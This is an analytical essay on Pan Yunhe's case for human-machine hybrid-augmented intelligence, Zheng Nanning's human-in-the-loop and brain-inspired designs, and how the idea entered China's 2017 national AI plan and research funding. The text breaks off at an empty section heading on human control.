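# Pan Yunhe's Case for Human-Machine Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence

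## Pan Yunhe's argument for combining people and machines

Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence is a direction in artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to combine human and machine abilities so that together they do better than either alone. The Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe proposed it in 2016 as part of "AI 2.0", his name for a new stage of AI shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and new social demands. In 2017 Zheng Nanning, another Chinese researcher, turned the idea into system designs, and the Chinese government included it in its national AI plan.

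Pan studied architecture at Tongji University in Shanghai, earned a master's in computer science at Zhejiang University, and became a pioneer of computer-aided design and computer art in China, according to the Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan*. He recalls in the People's Daily piece *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (2026) that he was one of Zhejiang's first five AI graduate students, in 1978. He later became president of the university and then executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, where he proposed and led a large study, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". The study led to his 2026 book, *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher's biography for the book also credits him with a key role in drafting the national plan.

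### From past failures to AI 2.0

Pan (2016) made the argument in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a five-page paper in the journal *Engineering*. He wrote it a few months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Investors were investing heavily in AI, and Pan wanted to know which kind China should pursue in these conditions. He began with three earlier occasions when hopes for AI had collapsed.

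In 1973 James Lighthill reported in England that AI's progress was disappointing and recommended cancelling research on robots. Pan comments that the field was still in its infancy. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its "fifth-generation computer" project, which was to link 1,000 processing units into a machine that could draw inferences, listen and speak. After ten years and 850 million dollars, the project had produced no breakthrough on the key technical problems, and Pan infers that innovation and software should lead AI, with hardware in support. His last case is Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all of human common sense by hand. Search engines and big data overtook it, and it was in decline by the end of the 1990s. Pan concludes that people cannot feed a machine the knowledge it needs item by item, and that the machine has to gather knowledge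 from its environment automatically.

He concludes from all three that AI failed because it did not fit the changing "information environment", meaning the data, networks and devices that surround it. He argues that AI is driven forward both by research and by this environment, with the social goals that come with it, but that the environment is always the stronger force.

Cyc supports this lesson well. The other two cases support it less, since Pan himself attributes the 1973 failure to the youth of the field and the Japanese one to a misplaced faith in hardware. He does not consider other explanations, such as weak algorithms. Three selected failures also give little support for the word "always". A more modest version of the claim, that new sources of data make new kinds of AI possible, has held up much better, since the large language models of the following decade learned mainly from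 text that people had put online.

Pan then argues that the environment for AI had changed. Phones, sensors, wearable devices and vehicle networks had spread through cities, and Pan describes the result as a move from a world of two spaces, physical and human, to one of three, with cyberspace added. Academic curiosity had once driven most AI work, but demand now also came from hospitals, factories, transport systems and city governments. Data had grown in volume and variety, mixing text, images, sound and sensor readings. Pan expects this change in data to challenge the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, because the test is based on symbols.

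Pan holds that these changes alter the goal of the field. The founders of AI in 1956 wanted computers to simulate human intelligence. In his view, this aim is giving way to systems that combine machines with people, crowds that work through networks, and larger systems such as "intelligent cities" that connect people, machines and physical infrastructure.

The article turns this into five research directions for China:

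| Direction | What Pan wants from it | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behavior | AlphaGo; DeepMind software that runs cooling in a Google data center |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Organizing many people online to solve problems together | EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers helped to map nerve cells; Wikipedia |
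| Cross-media intelligence | Learning and reasoning across text, images, sound and video | Programs that describe videos in words |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Cooperation between human and machine intelligence | Wearable devices, exoskeletons, intelligent vehicles, collaborative surgery |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Machines and vehicles that work on their own | Unmanned aircraft and vehicles; intelligent factories |

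The label "AI 2.0" has since gained a second meaning. In Pandaily's *Sinovation Ventures Chairman Kai-Fu Lee Comments on ChatGPT*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee applies it to large models that train on huge amounts of data without human annotation. Pan's earlier and broader definition of AI 2.0 includes combining people with machines.

### The case for hybrids

Pan gives the hybrid direction only two short paragraphs, plus a few lines among his recommendations. He argues that human intelligence differs in kind from machine intelligence because it is natural and biological. He considers simulating it on a computer important, but thinks simulation yields at best a second version of what people already have. If a person and a computer cooperate, each can contribute something the other lacks, creating an augmented intelligence of "1 + 1 > 2". He expects this to improve problem-solving and decisions.

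The formula has two possible meanings. Taken literally, it means that the team achieves more than the sum of what its members achieve separately. This is hard to test because there is no common unit for adding a surgeon's achievements to a robot's. A weaker reading is that the team does better than its better member. A hybrid has to meet this standard to be worth building, since otherwise one could use the better member alone. Pan does not say which meaning he intends, and he offers no measurements for either.

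A difference in kind between people and machines does not guarantee even the weaker result. Two agents with different strengths gain from working together only if they divide the work sensibly or can tell which of them to believe when they disagree. A badly coordinated team can perform worse than its best member. The article does not explain how the people and machines in a hybrid should coordinate.

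Pan's examples show that such systems existed in 2016, which is all he claims for them. In collaborative surgery, the surgeon's judgment and the machine's precision both affect the outcome. An exoskeleton mostly adds strength to a wearer who already knows where to go, so it is an odd example of augmented *intelligence*. It does fit Pan's other idea that AI 2.0 would come so close to human life as to be "a part of the human body".

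In China, the idea of combining people with machines dates back to at least 1990, when Qian Xuesen, the scientist best known for his part in the country's missile and satellite programs, told a seminar that it was the way forward and that AI researchers were still handling very simple problems. According to People's Daily, researchers at the Qian Xuesen Library summarize his position as human-machine combination with people in the leading role. Qian knew Pan's work and wrote him a three-page letter of praise in 1991, but the letter was about how thinking in images might make up for the limits of logical reasoning in computers. In 2016, Pan does not cite Qian or repeat the condition that people should lead, and he judges the partnership by its results.

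Pan did not intend hybrids to replace autonomous systems, which are another of the five directions and which he also recommended. He argued that most robots modeled on animals had failed in use, while unmanned vehicles and automated machinery were easier and cheaper to develop. He thought it particularly important for Chinese manufacturing to grasp this trend. The two directions share some applications. Robotics and "aided education" appear under both. Hybrids also include "intelligent-driving" cars and autonomous systems include unmanned vehicles, but Pan gave no rule for deciding when a car should keep its driver.

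The following year, Pan still expected AI 2.0 to promote autonomous systems as well as hybrids. He says so in the editorial *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017), right after describing a step "from the pursuit of an intelligent machine to the hybrid-augmented intelligence", a phrase that on its own could suggest a change of course for the whole field. The issue's contents also reflect this wider scope, with reviews of unmanned autonomous systems, big data, crowd intelligence and cross-media analysis, but none devoted to hybrids.

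### The sixty-year forecast

Before he introduces hybrids, Pan considers whether machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence. He thinks this is possible in specialized fields, and he writes elsewhere in the article that AI already equaled or exceeded people at some kinds of recognition, control, translation and prediction. He calls it "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years" for general intelligence, which means before about 2076. He gives no reason for the number. The field was also 60 years old in 2016, and he may simply have projected that history forward.

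A decade later, the most striking evidence against him comes from science. Wang Shihan (2026), in *知名院士，发出警醒*, points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures to atomic precision, and to AI models that forecast the weather better than traditional methods. Wang also cites a trend report in which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence describes AI as growing into an "AI scientist", a system that can propose a hypothesis, design the experiment, analyze the data and draw the conclusion on its own.

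Pan could reply that protein structures and the weather are specialized fields, for which he made an exception. He could say the same of AlphaGo, which could only play Go. This reply is less convincing for an "AI scientist", because every science needs hypotheses, experiments and conclusions. Once a single kind of system excels in many specialized fields, specialized ability becomes hard to distinguish from general ability.

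Some evidence also supports Pan. The academy's report describes where the field is heading, and Wang gives no figures for how well such systems do a scientist's work. Large models also produce false statements because they make plausible guesses from statistics. Pan warned in September 2025 that such statements could cause serious problems in engineering and science, according to the GMT8 Press newswire item *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025).

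But that warning is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, let alone those of 2076. People make false statements too, and a machine could surpass them in general ability while still making errors.

Pan's forecast could still prove right or wrong. Machines have surpassed people in some specialized fields, as Pan acknowledged, and surpassing general intelligence requires much more. But fifty of the sixty years remain, which is a long time in a field that has advanced this far in ten. Whitfield Diffie, who won the Turing Award for his work in cryptography, expects machine intelligence to surpass people by 2050, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主* (2026). His prediction also comes without a supporting argument, but it now looks no bolder than Pan's.

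### If machines do surpass people

The case for hybrids does not logically depend on the forecast. Its premise is that people and machines differ, which could still be true after machines became stronger than people. The amount a person can add would change, however.

For example, suppose a machine gets 90 percent of cases right, a person gets 80 percent right, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 2 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.2), so a team that always recognized the right answer when either member had it would score 98 percent, eight points above the machine alone. If the machine improves to 99 percent, the team's maximum score rises to 99.8 percent, and the person can add at most 0.8 of a point.

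Meanwhile, the person has more chances to do harm. With the better machine, the person is right and the machine wrong in 0.8 percent of cases, while the machine is right and the person wrong in 19.8 percent. The person could spoil about 25 right answers for every wrong one they could correct, compared with a little over two with the weaker machine. So hybrids can remain useful after machines surpass people, but only if the person's errors differ from the machine's and the team is good at knowing which answer to trust. Pan assumes something like the first condition and does not discuss the second.

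Science may become a test of both conditions. Wang thinks that AI may take the lead in discovery, leaving human scientists to ask the questions and judge the results. Much of people's contribution would then shift from finding answers to checking them, which would be useful only if they could still tell good work from bad. Software may also take over part of the checking. According to Zhidongxi, Diffie expects AI to become a tool for proving mathematically that programs meet their specifications.

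The computer scientist Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the key question is how people can form better teams with AI tools. Wang reports that Yao also expected AI to be very different within five years, so evidently one can foresee rapid progress and still favor hybrids. In that report, Yao did not compare such teams with machines working alone, which is the comparison that would settle the matter.

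### What Pan has said since

There is little later evidence of Pan's views on replacement and general AI. In the 2017 editorial, Pan calls AI 2.0 "more explainable, robust, open, and general" and expects remarkable progress over the coming decades. He thus wants AI to be more general, but he does not say whether machines will overtake people or take over their work. Lyu and Wu (2023) cite both of Pan's texts in their *Engineering* editorial, *Toward a More General Empowering Artificial Intelligence*, but their views on general AI are not evidence of his.

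Pan's speeches are known mostly from short news reports. In Ningbo in September 2024, he divided the history of AI into a first stage of about fifty years, which focused on reasoning and action, and AI 2.0, which he now said focused on recognition and generation. According to Qian Chenfei's report, *中国工程院院士潘云鹤:人工智能将瞄准“创造”*, Pan said that generative AI had aimed at a large new goal in simulating human intelligence, and that AI would next aim to create things that have never existed. In 2016, simulation had been the old goal, to be succeeded by human-machine hybrids and crowds. If the report is accurate, the success of generative models had made it a goal again. Pan placed large models at the core of big-data and cross-media intelligence, two of his original five directions, and the report includes no remarks from him about hybrids.

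A year later, according to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), he suggested that it may be more natural to build mature specialized models first and then train them together into a general one, as people become specialists before they become generalists. Developers usually do the opposite, starting with a general model and adapting it to particular fields. He also warned of false statements that same day. The GMT8 Press item gives professional and textbook-quality training data as the remedies and does not mention having a person check the output. He was clearly willing to see general models built, but he did not say in either report how, or when, they would compare with human intelligence.

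The 2026 book keeps the structure from ten years earlier. The contents list in Pan gives hybrid-augmented intelligence its own chapter, directly before the one on autonomous unmanned systems, and the publisher's description mentions unleashing human creativity. None of these later texts and reports repeats or withdraws the sixty-year forecast. News items of a paragraph or two leave out most of a speech, so they cannot show that he had dropped the subject.

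## How Zheng Nanning's designs combine people and machines

Pan's article left open how the people and machines in a hybrid should divide their work. Zheng Nanning, who directs the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University, proposed an answer the following year. In his 2016 acknowledgements, Pan had thanked Zheng and seven other professors for "many constructive conversations".

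*Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2017) surveys the field and sets out a basic framework for hybrid-augmented systems. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, where Pan led the AI 2.0 study, supported the work, and the paper cites Pan for the idea that "1 + 1" can equal more than 2.

The survey's argument differs from Pan's. Zheng and his co-authors say AI's long-term goal is to make machines learn and think like human beings, an aim Pan had said was giving way to others. They argue that human life is so uncertain and vulnerable, and its problems so open-ended, that machines cannot completely replace people "no matter how intelligent machines are". Unlike Pan's sixty-year forecast, this claim has no time limit.

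Uncertainty alone does not establish such a strong claim, because people also make mistakes on uncertain and open-ended problems. The argument also needs the premise that people will always handle some of these problems better than any machine could. The claim is easier to defend than it first appears, however, because a machine that took over 99 of a profession's 100 tasks would not have replaced people "completely".

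### Two kinds of hybrid

From this premise, Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI systems need either the participation of people or a model of human thinking. They accordingly define two types:

- A **human-in-the-loop system** requires human interaction. A person is a working part of it and can change the result.
- A **brain-inspired hybrid system**, which the survey calls "cognitive computing based", has a model of human thinking built into its machine-learning software. It need not involve a person when it runs.

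The premise that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people supports the human-in-the-loop type much better than the type that builds a cognitive model into a machine. If the premise is true, a machine with such a model cannot completely replace people either. Building in the model may still be a good way to improve the machine, but Pan argued for hybrids because people contribute something that machines lack.

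### How the referral loop works

In the human-in-the-loop design, a model learns from training data and then predicts an answer for each new case. The system also computes a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Many programs that sort cases into categories already assign a probability to each category, and the highest probability can serve as the score.

The system outputs high-confidence answers directly and refers doubtful ones to a person for further judgment. The person's answer then updates the training data and the knowledge base, so that the model can learn from these difficult cases.

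The score thus determines whether the model or a person handles each case. The design is meant to reduce human participation "as much as possible". If the model learns well from people's answers, fewer cases will be doubtful, and people will have less and less to do.

Whether such a team does better than its members depends on the confidence score. In an invented example, the machine alone would get 800 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a person alone would get 1,000 wrong. The system refers the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores to the person and leaves the other 9,000 to the machine.

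| Arrangement | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 800 | – | 800 |
| Person alone | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referral with an informative score | 360 | 200 | 560 |
| Referral with an uninformative score | 720 | 100 | 820 |

When the score is informative, the machine's mistakes are concentrated in the cases it refers to a person. In the example, the machine would have made 440 of its 800 errors on those 1,000 cases. The cases are hard for people too, so the person gets 200 of them wrong, twice the usual rate. The person's 200 errors replace the machine's 440, so the team makes 240 fewer errors than the machine would alone.

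If the score is uninformative, the referred cases are no harder than the rest. The machine would have made 80 errors on them, at its usual rate of 8 percent, while the person makes 100. Referral therefore adds 20 errors, so the team does worse than the machine alone, even though the person does the work properly.

Referral reduces errors only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the machine *on the referred cases*. The person does not have to be better overall, and in this example is not. But the design is fragile because the benefit depends on the machine's own confidence score.

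Besides wages, accuracy is a reason to limit human participation in this example. The person would make 800 errors on the 9,000 easier cases, compared with the machine's 360, so referring every case would raise the total from 560 to 1,000. Referring none would bring it back up to 800. The best amount of participation lies in between, and "as much as possible" is the right instruction only if it means as much as accuracy allows.

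*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a later paper on teams of people and large language models, lists calibration of confidence as one of two key requirements for a team to outperform both its members. Calibration here means that more confident judgments tend to be more accurate, and the requirement applies to the people as well as the models. Zheng's basic loop scores only the machine's confidence, so it gives a person's guess the same weight as a judgment the person is certain of.

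Calibration also affects how designers can set up the referral. To pick the 1,000 most doubtful cases, they only need scores that rank the cases in roughly the right order. But to send out every answer scored above 95 percent, they need scores that match how often the answers are right. If answers scored at 95 percent were right only 80 percent of the time, designers would send out many more errors than they expected.

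AIhub's *rethinking human in the loop for artificial augmented intelligence* (2022) describes a working loop of this kind, in which a model labels data and passes uncertain cases to human annotators. In a test on new data, the model was confident about 72.2 percent of its predictions, and 90.2 percent of those were correct. For every 10,000 cases, people would have to label about 2,800, and about 700 wrong answers would pass through unreviewed. The figures show a large saving in labor, but not whether the team was more accurate than human annotators working alone.

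The same test included classes that the model had never learned. The model gave low confidence to 82.6 percent of these cases, which is impressive because a referral system is largely meant to detect unfamiliar cases. It confidently labeled the other 17 percent or so, and those labels had to be wrong because the model had not yet learned the right ones.

Training a model on the results can spread such mistakes. The model that AIhub describes learned from the annotators' answers and from "pseudo-labels", its own predictions treated as correct. If these pseudo-labels were roughly as accurate as the confident predictions in the test, about one in ten was wrong. In the invented example, the person's 200 errors would also enter the training data, along with the 800 correct answers, unless somebody checked them first.

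### Building human thinking into the machine

The brain-inspired type is designed to reproduce abilities that people use when they lack the time or information to work everything out. Zheng and colleagues identify its basic elements as intuitive reasoning, causal models, and memory that changes as knowledge grows. Intuition lets a system narrow its options quickly, before it examines any in detail. A causal model represents what causes what, so the system can predict the effects of an action. Memory lets the system apply past experience to a new scene and revise what it has stored.

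The survey uses AlphaGo as an example. Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one neural network, initially trained on human games, to suggest promising moves, and another to estimate which player was ahead. A search program then explored the suggested moves in more depth. The networks guided this search in a way similar to a strong player's intuition.

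AlphaGo shows that this approach can work extremely well, but it is a strange example of a partnership between people and machines. Lee Sedol played against it, and the DeepMind team member who placed its stones on the board had no say in where they went. People contributed their knowledge beforehand, through the recorded games and the program's design, but this is true of a great deal of AI. Pan had used AlphaGo to illustrate a different direction, big-data-based intelligence. If the program fits both categories, "hybrid" in the brain-inspired sense excludes very little.

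Other researchers have treated this type as a form of automation. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese paper, keeps a person in the loop for open-ended tasks with high uncertainty. For tasks with lower uncertainty, it recommends letting machines lead the decisions, with cognitive models built into automated workflows. This division fits Zheng's premise better than his own definition does, because it keeps people in the tasks where he considers them irreplaceable.

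Specialists in human-computer interaction have adopted both of Zheng's types and added the condition that humans keep control. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) sets the goal of "human-controlled hybrid intelligence" and proposes combining cognitive computing with the human-in-the-loop method, possibly through brain-computer interfaces. The combination makes sense because a machine that models human thinking may be easier to work with, but it gives people no control over the result unless its designers also provide a way to intervene.

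### Who has the last word

The definition of a human-in-the-loop system requires only that a person can change the result, so the person does not always make the final decision. Zheng's applications distribute this power in different ways.

Medical diagnosis is the simplest case. The machine can compare a patient's data with far more records than a doctor could remember, while the doctor examines the patient and judges the doubtful findings. The doctor makes the final decision on any case they see. A hospital would still have to decide whether a doctor must also sign off on diagnoses with high confidence scores. Under a strict referral rule, the doctor would see only the cases with low scores. If the doctor reviews everything, the confidence score only helps them decide where to look most carefully, and much of the saving in labor is lost.

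In shared driving, the driver can take over when the automated system reaches its limits, but the machine may also intervene against the driver. This is justified when the driver has fallen asleep, or when a collision is too close for the driver to respond in time. But the machine then needs to estimate the driver's reliability as well as its own, which the basic referral loop does not do. If it mistakes a deliberate swerve for a loss of control, it could override the driver's better decision.

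The survey also discusses autonomous driving in connection with the brain-inspired type, as an application of a learning method based on competition between models, so cars can belong to either of Zheng's categories. The definitions do not specify when a car should keep its driver.

Public security raises a further difficulty because the person whom a system identifies is outside the loop. Suppose a system searches camera images for a wanted person and follows the referral loop. An officer would decide the uncertain matches, but a confident match would go straight to the police on the street unless the agency required a review. A patient can usually question a doctor, and a driver is in the car, but someone who does not know that a camera has matched their face cannot correct the machine or the officer.

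The consequences of an error also differ between applications. The invented example counted all mistakes equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, and a wrongful arrest harms someone who gained nothing from the search. Designers can have the system refer cases to a person based on the likely harm of a mistake as well as its probability. A 5 percent chance of a fatal error may then deserve a person's attention more than a 40 percent chance of a harmless one. However, someone has to decide in advance how harmful each kind of mistake is, and that choice affects the outcome.

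### From referral to intent

In more recent talks, Zheng places people at a different point in the process. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025*, report that he divided the history of AI into four stages at a conference in Shanghai that July. In the first, people gave machines knowledge and rules. In the second, people selected by hand the data features that machines learned from. In the third, the present stage of deep learning, machines learn from raw data and labels. In the fourth, "intent-driven intelligence", machines would perceive and understand the world as people do, act on tasks and goals that people give them, and achieve general AI.

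On this account, people contribute less and less detail. They once supplied the rules, then the features, then the labels, and will eventually supply only the goal. Setting the goal is arguably the most important form of influence, but it happens at the start, whereas the referral loop brought a person in when the system was unsure. A system could do both by stopping to ask when it was unsure what its user wanted, but the short newspaper summary of the talk mentions only the tasks and goals.

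In one example from July 2026, Zheng told a manufacturer that a company could give a product's final specifications to a system resembling an inspection engineer, according to Yu Yan's report *郑南宁院士谈具身智能* (2026). The system would supervise production and help human engineers manage and schedule it. Engineers would still work in this factory, but the machine would do much of the checking.

His response to uncertainty has also changed. In 2017, he treated it as the reason machines needed people or models of human thinking. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the world as complex and uncertain, but recommends machines that learn by acting in it through a physical body. In the People's Daily article *具身智能，在物理世界中成长* (2026), Zheng likewise says that changing light, hidden objects and unfamiliar materials require a system that can keep adapting. He describes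 AI as an important aid to doctors in surgery and rehabilitation, but when he discusses self-driving cars, he says the system perceives the road, plans the route and controls the vehicle, and doesn't mention a driver.

Zheng may not have changed his mind. The texts concern embodied intelligence, meaning AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, and he still directs a national laboratory for hybrids. In the July talk, he also said that large models are especially weak at causal reasoning and that their false statements can make an AI agent act wrongly. Some models now check their own work, but he did not think this had solved the problem. Causal models were a basic element of the brain-inspired type in 2017, so by his own account an important part of that design was still unfinished nine years later.

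These weaknesses also matter for the human-in-the-loop type. Zheng describes such false statements as coherent but factually unsupported. If they also receive high confidence scores, the referral loop will not send them to a person for correction.

*Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Zhejiang University, divides hybrids into the same two types but makes a bolder claim for them. It defines hybrids as human-machine systems that are stronger than either people or machines alone, and calls the approach an "ultimate trustworthy" way to develop AI. The definition doesn't show whether a particular design will meet it. The team with the uninformative score in the example had all the parts of a human-in-the-loop system and still did worse than its machine alone.

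To trust even a strong system, people need some way to tell when it is wrong, which is still difficult with the brain-inspired type. In the People's Daily article, Zheng hopes that models combining information, the physical world and cognition will bring machines closer to the overall structure of human thought. The first obstacle he lists is the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot adequately explain how the models reach their decisions.

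## How the idea entered Chinese state policy

Five months after Zheng and his co-authors published their survey, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 Plan"). The plan set the goal of making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030 and made hybrid-augmented intelligence a national research priority. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) uses several English names for hybrid-augmented intelligence, including "hybrid enhanced intelligence" and "human-machine blended intelligence".

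The opening of the Plan resembles Pan's argument. The State Council writes that after sixty years AI has entered a new stage, driven by the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and strong economic and social demand. It then names five focuses of development, which are the five directions Pan proposed in 2016. The Chinese original also lists them in the same order, except that crowd intelligence has moved.

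The government was already interested in AI before Pan's article appeared. Its *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (CSET), issued about seven months earlier in May 2016, was meant to support new businesses and industries. Others were also offering advice. After AlphaGo's victory, the journal *科技导报* published a separate proposal (2016) for developing China's AI technology and industry. Because the general enthusiasm for AI had many sources, the clearest trace of Pan in the 2017 Plan is its division of the field into five directions.

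### Pan's part in the drafting

The publisher's biography for Pan's 2026 book calls his role in drafting and carrying out the Plan "pivotal". It also says he pushed for AI to be added to the "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" megaprojects, a group of large state research programs. Authors usually supply or approve such biographies, so these claims need independent support.

The evidence that Pan helped write the Plan is mostly circumstantial. *How does AI reshape the world?* (Liu, 2017) reports that he spoke about China's new generation of AI at a congress in Tianjin on June 29, 2017, three weeks before the Plan's release. He evidently had a public role in presenting the subject, but he could have given the same talk as leader of the Academy's study without having written any of the Plan.

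The best scholarly evidence is *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020), in which Wu, Lu and Zhu describe themselves as experts "involved in various stages of the plan". Wu Fei belonged to the same institute at Zhejiang University as Pan and has published with him. This confirms that academics took part, including one who worked closely with Pan, but it does not establish what Pan contributed.

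The ministries also had a lot of influence on the Plan. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* reported that Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology, had announced that the Plan was ready and would soon be published. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) concluded that his ministry and the related science bureaucracy had clearly driven the document. They compared it to a list for Santa and thought that some passages were there only to satisfy different agencies. Such bargaining makes it unlikely that the Plan was one adviser's work.

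Pan probably influenced the Plan considerably, given his position at the Academy and the Plan's match with his five directions. His role may have been "pivotal", but the public evidence does not show which passages he drafted or what he argued for in private.

### The overlap with Zheng's survey

The Plan contains three boxes of technical priorities, on basic theories, key technologies and supporting platforms. Each box has an entry on hybrid-augmented intelligence, and these entries share many topics with Zheng's survey.

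| Topic in Zheng's survey | Counterpart in the Plan |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop systems | Theories: hybrids in which "the human is in the loop" |
| Intuitive reasoning and causal models | Theories: intuitive machine reasoning and causal models |
| Memory that changes as knowledge grows | Theories: associative recall models and knowledge evolution |
| Cloud robotics, in which robots share remote computing | Theories: methods for coordinating cloud robots |
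| Shared driving | Technologies: "human-machine collective driving"; platforms: research and testing for joint driving |
| Online learning | Technologies: online intelligent learning; platforms: online education |
| Industrial risk | Platforms: analysis of complexity and risk in industrial development |

Some of this could be coincidence, since any Chinese AI researcher asked in 2017 for uses of human-machine cooperation might have suggested driving or education. The theoretical topics are more distinctive, because few people would independently have chosen intuitive reasoning, causal models and the evolution of memory and knowledge as foundations for hybrids and listed them in that order.

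The two texts almost certainly have a common origin. Zheng or one of his co-authors may have drafted the entries, or officials may have taken them from the published survey. Both texts may also have drawn on the Academy's AI 2.0 study, which had brought many of the same experts together. The dates do not show which explanation is correct, because a draft of the Plan could have been circulating before the survey appeared in February. The overlap is good evidence that this group's ideas reached the State Council, but it does not show who wrote the entries.

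The Plan's technical detail matches Zheng's, including both of his types of hybrid intelligence. The state therefore adopted a definition under which a hybrid system can run without a person involved.

### Where the Plan goes beyond Pan

Pan wanted people and machines to contribute different abilities, but the State Council's goal sounds more like a contest between them. The council called for hybrid systems "where learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

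"Exceed" can fit Pan's view, since a team that does better than its human member exceeds human intelligence in a sense. "Approach" is harder to explain, because a system that includes a capable person would fall short of human intelligence only if the machine made that person perform worse. The phrase makes much more sense for Zheng's brain-inspired type, which could gradually catch up with people.

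On that reading, the State Council is far more optimistic in the Plan than Pan is in his sixty-year forecast. It sets no date for this goal, but it expects major breakthroughs in hybrid intelligence by 2030. "Learning and reflection" are also general abilities, so Pan's exception for specialized fields would not easily cover them.

The Plan's support for autonomous systems is closer to Pan's own position, since he had recommended them. It covers self-driving vehicles, unmanned ships, service robots and factories without workers. It also extends to national defense, where AI is to support "command and decision-making", and to what the State Council calls social governance. There the government hopes that AI will detect changes in group psychology early and "take the initiative in decision-making and reactions" to help maintain social stability. Pan's idea of partnership is of little help in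 such cases, because an official may work closely with the machine while the people being monitored have no part in the system.

### Advice and money

On November 15, 2017, the science ministry announced a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, headed by Pan, to advise the government on "major deployments" in AI. Ben Murphy, translation lead at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists 16 other members of China's two national academies, including Zheng, along with three researchers, two professors and five people from industry.

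The ministry also needed other agencies to carry out the Plan. It led an implementation office with 15 of them, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), and three military organizations had seats in the office. The advisory committee included specialists in sharing technology between civilian and military users, and representatives of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek.

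Pan's appointment shows that the government trusted his judgment, but it came four months after the Plan, so it is only indirect evidence about the drafting. It is also unclear how much the committee did as a body. Murphy found media reports of only one other event that all its members attended, a work conference in February 2019. Members could still have given advice individually or in smaller groups.

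Pan and Zheng also had a channel to research funders through a paper they wrote with some of them. *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang, Lan et al., 2018) discusses priorities for the National Natural Science Foundation over the following five years. Pan and Zheng were among its 16 co-authors, three of whom worked for the foundation.

In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, a guide for research groups applying to the AI megaproject, the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan, roughly 80 million dollars, for 22 research tasks in 2020. For most of the applied work, applicants had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state. The ministry states that the project implements the 2017 Plan, and it keeps all five of Pan's directions.

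Two of the tasks are explicitly about hybrids. The first is to develop a car in which the driver and the automated system share authority. Applicants had to measure how accurately the system recognizes the driver's condition and predicts their intentions, and how quickly it reassigns control in an emergency. They also needed drivers to rate the system at least 8 out of 10 for predictability and satisfaction. These tests fill a gap in Zheng's basic referral loop. However, the ministry let the researchers decide who should prevail when the driver and the system disagree.

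The second task is online education, with trials to cover at least ten subjects, 20 schools and around 10,000 students. Researchers had to devise a Turing test for virtual tutors and teaching assistants. This is an odd way to measure a hybrid, because a tutor passes by imitating a human, and Pan had expected AI to move away from that goal. Students might also learn more from a tutor that is obviously a machine.

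In a task on cancer care, the ministry set a target that could work against human judgment. It wanted a system that explains its analysis of medical images and divides the work sensibly between people and machines, and it required doctors to accept more than 90 percent of the system's suggestions. A project would easily meet this target if doctors approved everything, but could miss it if they caught many mistakes. But the trials had to use pathology results as the standard of truth, so evaluators could check whether the doctors had been right to agree.

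The goal of other tasks is to do without people. One is to build swarms of at least 100 unmanned machines that can plan and make decisions by themselves, for uses such as disaster relief and regional logistics. Another is to develop factory inspection that matches and surpasses human inspectors, partly because manufacturers have trouble hiring them. Hybrids were clearly one interest among many, though their share of the budget cannot be calculated because it is not divided by task.

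The field has since gained a permanent institution, the national key laboratory for human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, and Song and Chen identify Zheng as its director. The laboratory is the most direct sign that the state still supports the field under its original name.

Zheng has also had access to the country's top leaders. In April 2025 he lectured the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, at a study session on AI. State media reported that he explained the subject and made policy suggestions, but did not say what they were. At the same session, Xi Jinping called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The State Council had used the same three adjectives in 2017, so Xi did not necessarily take them from Zheng. Chinese leaders also hear from other scientists. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist, lectured the standing committee of the national legislature in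 2018. His talk appeared in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

### What the state says about human control

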